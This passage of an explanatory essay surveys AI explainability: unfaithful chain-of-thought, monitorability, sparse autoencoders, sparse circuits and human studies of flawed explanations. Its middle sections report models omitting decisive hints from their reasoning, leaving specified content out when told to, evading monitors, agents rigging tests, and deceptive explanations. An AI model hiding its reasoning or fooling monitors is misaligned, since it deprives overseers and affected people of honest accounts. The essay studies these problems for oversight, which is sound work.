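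In another check, they train a model to forget one step of the reasoning and see whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the texts they could check contained a step that mattered. But a text passes this check if any one step matters, so the others could still be irrelevant or false.

Their main evidence comes from asking repeatedly. They reasoned that if a model omits a hint only because its account is compressed, some of its other attempts at the same question should mention it. For each question they generated 128 attempts and kept the n attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c of which mentioned the hint. The chance that k attempts drawn from these include at least one mention is

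1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts hardly helped.

These results show that a model can often mention a hint, but users need it to do so reliably. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but a user who asks once has an 87% chance of reading a text that leaves the professor out. Someone investigating a particular decision could generate more attempts to look for causes that the first text missed, but this would only help with the kinds of causes that the model sometimes mentions.

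Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning. Part of it did, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the loan example, the note could lead the model to write a one-sided review of the applicant's debts, and that review could then lead it to recommend refusal. The officer could read the arguments that produced the recommendation and check them against the file, but she could not find out why the review was one-sided.

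For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is therefore guaranteed to be a faithful account of that last stage. A lender could use this method to apply a written lending rule, although an error or bias in the translation would still need explaining. The method does not work for open-ended questions that no one can put into code.

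### More answers without written reasoning

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can solve a problem only by writing down intermediate steps, because the text must then contain those steps. If the model can solve the problem without writing them down, the text may contain little of the actual calculation.

Recent models can do much more without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

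The institute measured this with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. The times are estimates, and mathematics may not be typical of other work, but rough estimates alone can't explain an increase of almost seven times.

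Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. It also found that recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning.

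*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined what affects a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. The first ability improved with some changes to the network's design and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.) The second could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models.

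The finding about perplexity is awkward for developers, because the first stage of training is meant to make a model predict text better. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link holds, written reasoning will become less informative as a side effect of ordinary progress.

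Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that could answer without reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes, just as a student who can do a sum in her head may still write out honest working when asked. The measures show that the model's dependence on the text, an important safeguard, is weakening, but not how much of the text is now false.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still help a monitor

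Developers read written reasoning partly to catch misconduct, such as a coding agent rigging its own tests. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful for this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, calls this kind of oversight imperfect but valuable, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect whether reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

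Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 tasks, its reasoning reveals this in 60 of them, and a monitor reading that reasoning catches all 60 with no false alarms. The developer can stop those 60, but 40 of the 940 tasks that the monitor passes still involve misconduct. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a task involved misconduct from 10% to about 4%. The monitor is much better at finding some misconduct than at showing that a particular task was free of it.

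The refused loan applicant is in a worse position than the developer, because she needs the model's written reasoning to be right in her own case. The developer benefits even if it is revealing only in most cases.

Training may be able to make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. This stage improved monitoring for all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

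The reward has an advantage over training a model to satisfy a monitor, because there is no monitor for the model to learn to fool. But a reader can predict an output from reasoning that omits its cause. If the model writes "Her debt is too high, so I recommend refusal", the reader knows what it will recommend, though the manager's note could still have been the deciding factor.

### Rewriting internal activity as a few features

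Researchers can also look inside the network, without relying on what the model writes. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the same neuron can respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that XNNTab used on tabular data, is designed to replace these numbers with features that each have one meaning.

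*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a standard version, applied there to an image model. It turns each list x of 768 numbers into a list z of 8,192 feature strengths, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A second step converts z back into an approximation x̂ of the original list. Training minimises

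average of (x̂ − x)² + λ × average of |z|.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. The constant λ sets the penalty per unit of feature strength. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these tools, explains that developers can instead keep only the k strongest features active.

Suppose the activity for a loan application consists of a "debt" feature at strength 3 and an "address" feature at strength 0.1, pointing in unrelated directions. With λ at 0.4, applied to the sum of the strengths, recording debt at 2.8 and address at zero gives the lowest total. The penalty removes the weaker feature and understates the stronger one. A cap of one feature would keep debt at 3 but still drop the address. Neither description would help an auditor who wanted to know about the model's use of addresses.

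Sparsity and accuracy also conflict in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) shows that raising the sparsity penalty leaves fewer features active but increases the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary (a longer list of features to choose from) improves this trade-off.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured this relationship on GPT-4. With n features in the dictionary and k active at once, the error closely followed

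L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

The second term does not contain n, so enlarging the dictionary cannot remove it. The table gives errors calculated from this formula, in the study's units.

| Active features (k) | 1 million in dictionary | 16 million in dictionary | Floor for any dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
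| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With a dictionary of one million features, cutting the number of active features from 128 to 8 raises the error by about 70%. Making the dictionary 16 times as large reverses only part of that increase. With 128 active features and a dictionary of 16 million, about three-quarters of the remaining error is the floor, meaning the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. This floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve that applies only when few features are active. The study also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

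### What the remainder can hide

The error in the table is activity that the features do not describe. How much it matters depends on what the model does with that activity. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the unexplained share of the variation in activity, and notes that this figure does not measure the error's effect on the model's output. A large error in the output of a single layer may do little harm, because each layer adds only a small amount to the main stream of activity running through the network, but a large error in the main stream damages the model's predictions considerably.

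A more direct test swaps the real activity for the reconstruction and lets the model continue. *SAEBench* defines the resulting score, called *loss recovered*, as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's normal prediction error, H* its error with the reconstruction, and H₀ its error with the activity set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This score can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because deleting the activity usually makes the model's error much larger. If the normal error is 2.0, the error without the activity is 10.0 and the error with the reconstruction is 2.4, the score is 7.6/8, or 95%. But perplexity rises from about 7.4 to 11.0, so the features describe a noticeably worse model than the one in use, a weakness shared by any surrogate model.

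The features can also be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features the researchers had chosen. Autoencoders that mixed several true features had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one, so a developer who compared them only by error and sparsity would have rejected the correct one.

A sparse autoencoder can reduce its error by combining two topics into one feature. Suppose that texts mention debt, late payments or both, equally often, and that each mention adds 1 unit of activity in its own direction. The autoencoder has two features and can use only one per text. If its features are the true ones, "debt" and "late payments", it describes texts on a single topic exactly but misses half of each text that mentions both, for an average squared error of 1/3. If a mixed feature for "debt and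 late payments" replaces "late payments", only texts that mention late payments alone have any error. Their error is 1/2, so the average falls to 1/6. The mixed dictionary is just as sparse and has half the error, but it describes a text about late payments as partly about debt. A lender who relied on it would give some applicants a false account of what the model had detected in their files.

For this reason *SAEBench* treats the curve of error against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. It notes that small improvements in the curve need not make the features more useful, and that studies of new designs have often treated interpretability itself as secondary or reported inconclusive results on it. An auditor who already knows what to look for can more easily collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier to detect that one concept in the model's activity. An autoencoder is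 worth using for that job only if it performs at least as well as the classifier. The distinctive promise of autoencoders is to reveal features that nobody thought to look for. An unexplained remainder is most damaging in that use, because the auditor does not know what it contains.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

A list of active features shows what the model represents at one point, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. An *attribution graph*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic presented in 2025, connects features across layers for a single prompt. Each feature is a node, and each link shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. For the loan application, a graph might run from the words about her debts to a "high debt" feature, a "refuse" feature and finally the recommendation.

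The features do not reproduce the network's activity exactly, so the graph includes *error nodes* for the difference at each layer. An error node has links to later nodes, which show how much the unexplained activity contributed. It has no links from earlier nodes, because the method doesn't explain where that activity came from. If the labelled features contribute 7 units to the refusal and the error nodes contribute 3, the reader knows that 30% of the total is unexplained, but not whether it is harmless noise or the effect of the applicant's surname. An ordinary list of top factors doesn't show how much is unexplained.

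The error nodes do not account for everything missing from the graphs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the graphs did not fully explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. The graph could show that information about debt reached the recommendation without showing why the model drew on the debt figure rather than something else. Later researchers have made progress on this, though the results are seldom simple.

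Gao and colleagues also note that the links are too noisy to summarise across prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each one. An auditor using these graphs therefore faces the usual limits of explanations of single decisions. Diagrams built from sparse features can also be very large. An earlier method that used autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links to explain behaviour.

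### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to be less tangled, instead of describing a tangled network after training. Rudin recommends this approach. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron kept only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a *circuit*, that could still do it. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuit had to reach a prediction error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than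 in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. Each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

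A second circuit shows that such an explanation, unlike a saliency map, can let readers predict how a model will fail. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far and chooses two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten symbols averages 0.2 and gets two closing brackets, while a flat list with one in ten averages 0.1 and gets one. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 symbols averages only 0.05, so a reader would expect the model to treat it as flat and add only one closing bracket.

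Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole network, and long lists did cause the error. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list error. An explanation that correctly predicts new mistakes has passed a harder test than one that only fits known outputs, and it gives a developer something to fix.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed overall size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.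 On most tables of data, insisting on a readable model lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. The loss is much larger for language models, where the readable ones can do simple tasks such as closing brackets but cannot hold a conversation.

Even these models are not fully readable. On harder tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other work. The main parts of the quotation circuit had 41 connections with the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, and the bracket circuit's channels had 283. Gao and colleagues also caution that holding nodes at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, and that very capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

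*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each non-zero weight does in several sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues. A substantial fraction of these weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. The share is larger still if it includes the zero weights, which are trivially explained. But a complete set of explanations would be too long for anyone to use. Reading ten million of them at five seconds each would take about 19 months without a break, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights act together, since one weight can take part in many circuits.

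Organisations that want to use a sparse model to explain a model they already use need a way to link the two. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at each layer. They then altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the translator to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark, which suggests that the two models represented the quotation in corresponding ways. A similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect, and both experiments used ordinary models with only four layers. For the most capable models, Gao and colleagues propose explaining only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

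## Experiments with people: what sparse, incomplete and incorrect explanations do to understanding and decisions

A false explanation can improve people's decisions if it persuades them to follow good advice, and people can read a faithful one without understanding the model any better. Researchers run experiments to find out when this happens. Some ask participants to predict a model's outputs, a test called *forward simulation*. Others ask them to describe how the model works or rate how well they understand it. Other experiments give people the model's advice and count how many of their decisions are right. The main worry in these is *overreliance*, which means following the model when it is wrong. The same explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, which is partly why studies disagree.

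### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness of explanations (whether they are true of the system) and their completeness (how much of the system they cover). Their music recommender found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with paper explanations to consult. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

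The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version replaced all 100 trees with one trained to imitate them, and the least sound used a tree with a single feature. To vary completeness, the researchers showed five, ten or fifteen of the similar listeners, and gave some groups a flow chart of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones.

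In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the soundest and most complete explanation earned three of the top four scores, while most of those who received the middling one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanation to overwhelm people and the middling one to work best. Complete but unsound explanations produced the second-highest average score, and sound but incomplete ones produced some of the worst scores. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

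With only four or five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed that order. The scoring also favours more complete explanations, because people who have read more facts about a system can make more correct statements about it.

Low soundness did reduce trust. The three lowest trust scores all came from the group that saw single-feature trees, and one member of that group complained that the explanation kept returning to loudness. Participants in that group sensed that something was wrong but could not tell what. They rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete, when the opposite was true. All 17 participants in the study also filled gaps with guesses, assuming at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs.

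Detail also had drawbacks. People who saw the real trees looked at them often, and those who also had the flow chart consulted it only about half as often as people with the single-feature trees. Those who saw the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others.

### Visible formulas and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested sparsity on a much larger scale, in four experiments with 3,800 online participants and hypotheses published in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000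 per square foot, while others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so the groups differed almost only in how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

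The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment had the same result, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical US levels.

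In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and seeing its formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The fourth used only the two-feature model and had 800 participants, half of whom saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. With the warning, the difference nearly vanished for one unusual apartment and was no longer significant for a more extreme one.

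Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to *information overload*, in which people busy with the formula overlook the strange apartment. The warning's success fits this account, but two coefficients are not much information. A visible formula may instead make a wrong price look justified, because people can see how the bathrooms add up to it. A warning would help in either case. In a small pilot, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price before they saw that price. They had apparently learned the formula, including how it treats bathrooms.

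The evidence for overload is better for the eight-feature formula. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. Rudin recommends sparse models partly because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Eight coefficients are within that range, but multiplying and adding them is harder than holding them in mind, so the number of factors people can handle depends on what they have to do with them.

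That may also explain why the most detailed explanation worked best for the music recommender. Those participants had up to two hours to study paper sheets, and a researcher repeatedly asked them how the system worked. The apartment participants did a short online task in which they had to produce a price. Detail may help people who are trying to learn how a system works and distract people who need to notice something odd about the case in front of them. Neither study varied the time or the task, so this is only a plausible explanation.

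A bank that gives its loan officers a readable scoring table could face the same problem. An officer checking that the points add up may not notice that someone has entered an applicant's annual income as her monthly income. A separate warning about unusual values would guard against this without hiding the table.

### How far a highlight can be misplaced

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether a mostly correct explanation is good enough for people to learn how a model behaves. They used 200 university graduates and a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Random ups and downs elsewhere looked much the same, so participants needed a coloured highlight to find the stretch that mattered. The highlight did not show whether to look for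 a peak or a valley, so participants had to work that out.

The researchers moved the highlight sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay in the right place. A displaced highlight is less sound and less complete, because it marks something irrelevant and misses part of what matters. Each participant saw highlights at only one of these four levels. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

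| Highlight in the right place | Average share of answers predicted correctly | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20, would matter. Average accuracy fell by 14.6 points between the 100% and 70% groups, but by only 1.9 points between the 70% and 55% groups, where the data rule out a drop of 10 or more. The researchers interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

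The results level off at least partly because accuracy could hardly fall any further. The 70% group was already within five points of guessing. If everyone in a group guessed on all 20 lines, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 11 points. It was 13.1 points at 70% and 12.5 at 55%, so most of these people may have been guessing. The threshold, if there is one, is the point where this explanation stopped being useful for this task. Errors beyond that point could still do harm when people rely on an explanation for something else.

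When explanations went from 100% to 85% faithful, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Slightly misplaced highlights might therefore do no harm or quite a lot. The estimate is imprecise because participants differed so much. Even with perfect highlights, one cluster scored high and another stayed near chance. A developer could not cite this experiment as evidence that an 85% faithful explanation is good enough, especially since overlap with a known region is only one way to measure faithfulness.

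Some people predicted the AI well without being able to say what it did. With perfect highlights, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right. Twelve of them named the peaks and valleys, nine named a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high. The other eleven may have learned to recognise shapes without being able to describe them. The researchers may also have misclassified a few of the short written answers.

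This matters to anyone who has to pass an explanation on. A loan officer might correctly predict most of a model's refusals because she believes it rejects people with low incomes, when it actually rejects people with high debts and the two usually go together. She would then give applicants a false reason. Forward simulation would not reveal her mistake unless the test included people with low incomes and low debts.

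Baer and colleagues used no real AI model. Every group also received some kind of highlight, so the experiment cannot show whether a badly misplaced highlight misleads people or is merely useless to them. Its advantage over earlier experiments is that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the faithfulness scores of explanations and people's ability to predict the behavior of image models. On some datasets, people shown the more faithful explanations did worse. But the explanations also differed in appearance and complexity, either of which could have affected the results.

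### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they can do. In the experiment with highlighted lines, 59% of those with perfect highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, 40% agreed, as did 37% in the 55% group, though both groups predicted the AI's answers little better than chance.

With perfect highlights, people who gave higher ratings also predicted somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. At lower quality, most correlations were close to zero. A user who feels she understands a model therefore has some reason to trust that feeling when the explanation is faithful, but she usually can't check that.

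People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Many evaluations nevertheless rely on ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 118 people compared three explanation methods. In questionnaires, counterfactual explanations scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review counts this study among its most rigorous, but the participants were not medical experts, and their ratings do not show that counterfactuals would help doctors make better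 diagnoses.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

Several researchers have deliberately given people false explanations. Most of these explanations were false about the subject, such as a bird or a building, and the researchers did not establish whether they were also false about the model. An explanation can give a bad reason for identifying a bird, such as the branch it sits on, and still be faithful if the model used that reason. These experiments are therefore better evidence about persuasion than about explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

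Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI. A preliminary test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The researchers chose the birds so that the AI identified exactly half of them correctly. The AI's explanation was either a short text or three photographs of similar birds. The researchers counted a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

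Incorrect explanations made non-experts less accurate. With text explanations, their accuracy was 48.8% when the explanation was correct and 42.9% when it was not. With photographs, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. One reason was that mismatched photographs made non-experts who had started with a wrong answer 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's right one.

Experts found the AI's wrong answers more convincing when the explanation was "correct", meaning that the photographs consistently showed the species the AI had named. When an expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, experts kept their own answer 29% of the time with these photographs and 57% of the time with mismatched ones.

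The mismatched photographs may have described the AI accurately. They were the pictures most similar to the bird, according to features that software had extracted from the images. Three different species could mean that the AI had trouble telling them apart, in which case the experts were right to treat the mismatch as a warning. A developer who made the photographs consistent would remove that warning.

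Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked whether incorrect explanations do lasting harm. They divided 160 people equally into four groups and asked them to identify three architectural styles. Three of the groups had help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Its advice was always right, but one group also received explanations that described features of a different style. Afterwards, everyone identified buildings without help and described each style in writing. Another language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

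| Group | Correct with AI | Correct afterwards, alone | Change from test before the task | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% (no help) | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

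While they had help, people given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone. Part of the loss came from people overriding correct advice. The difference between the two explanation groups in the final test is less certain. The 9-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), although the paper's summary describes impaired ability to do the task. The group with correct explanations had also started almost 7 points ahead, so the two groups' gains differed by only 2.5 points.

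The written descriptions are better evidence of harm, because people given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people given advice alone. They had learned to identify the buildings about as well, but were worse at explaining why their answers were right. This is a problem for a professional who has to justify a decision or teach someone else to make it.

Cabitza and Natali (2024) found something similar with logic puzzles, where misleading explanations influenced people even though the accompanying advice was accurate. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI). But bad explanations do not always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful reasons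 than when it gave none, and participants tended to stay with their own intuitions. The results may differ because most people have opinions about pop songs, whereas few know enough about architectural styles to argue with an explanation.

False explanations can also be more convincing than true ones. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people each rated whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and they made people believe false headlines more, and true ones less, than a wrong verdict alone. People who were better at questioning their first impressions were not necessarily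 protected, but people found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the verdict.

The researchers discarded weak explanations before the experiment, so it measured how persuasive good deceptions can be rather than how persuasive a typical AI error is. Their checking may also have been imperfect. Flight recorders are bright orange, but one of the published examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the statement that it is bright orange as deceptive.

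### Why studies of decisions disagree

Most organisations that use explanations hope they will improve decisions, but results conflict on whether they do. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map, though the last increase was not significant.

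*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely enable *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* both report a benefit. But the strep throat study tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

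That choice can determine the result. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree on 40 of 100 applications, and the model is right on 30 of these and the officer on 10. If she accepts the model's answer half the time, regardless of who is right, she decides 15 + 5 = 20 of the disputed cases correctly. Now suppose that, with an explanation, she accepts the model's answer 70% of the time but is no better at telling good advice from bad. She gets 21 + 3 = 24 right. That is four more correct decisions, although she also accepts two more of the model's mistakes.

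If she and the model are each right in 20 of the disputed cases, the same explanation doesn't change how many she gets right overall. If the researchers include only cases where the model is right, the explanation appears to raise her accuracy on disputed cases from 50% to 70%. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model will look useful if the model is usually right in disputes and harmful if it is usually wrong. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

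Studies that include wrong advice often find overreliance. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations helped people classify images considerably better while they had the AI's help, but also made them more likely to copy its wrong answers. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* describes an experiment in which people assessing innovations deferred more to an AI's wrong decisions when it gave reasons. The advice itself can also do harm. According to *An Exploratory Study*, Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased an AI against groups such as elderly or obese patients, and found that clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when they used it.

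Explanations reduced overreliance in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Spitzer and colleagues describe. The experiments suggest that an explanation does this only if it makes advice easier to check. If a refusal cites an unpaid debt of £8,000, for example, a loan officer can open the file and confirm the figure. A chart that gives debt a weight of 0.4 may be more faithful to the model, but it is harder to check, because she would have to know whether 0.4 was reasonable for this applicant. That is about as hard as assessing the application herself.

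Expertise helps people reject explanations that look wrong, but it may protect them less when a wrong conclusion comes with convincing reasons. With the AI's help, Morrison's experts did better than they or the AI did alone, whether the explanations were correct or incorrect. The non-experts improved more but only came close to the AI's 50%. But experts also know what good supporting evidence looks like, and a consistent set of photographs led many of them to abandon a correct answer.

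### Leaving out what people already know

People who rely on AI advice may lose the skill to work without it, or never acquire it. Explanations could in principle prevent this by teaching users, but *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* found no notable benefit to long-term learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) suspected that the content of the explanations was part of the problem. Most explanations list every factor in favour of the AI's choice, including those the user has already considered.

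Their system predicts what a typical person would choose, compares this with the AI's choice, and mentions only the factors on which the two differ. In the loan example, an officer who looks mainly at income would expect the refused applicant to be approved. A full list would include the steady income, the high debt and the short credit history. The contrastive version would leave out the income and give only the debt and credit history, which outweighed it.

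In an experiment, 628 people chose suitable exercises for others with an AI's help. Contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one a person would likely make, improved people's own skill significantly more than full lists of reasons did, with no loss of accuracy while they had the AI's help. The contrastive explanations were shorter and left out true reasons, but brevity may not be the only reason they worked better, because they also compared two options. People seemed to learn less when the AI's choice was compared with a random alternative, but that difference was only marginally significant.

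Another group made their own choice first, and the system then compared it with the AI's. They learned about as much and were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's choice compared with a predicted one, but they felt less competent and less in control. This is a drawback for organisations that want to prevent the errors in the apartment experiments by having staff decide before they see the model. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so we don't know whether the skills would last through months of routine use.

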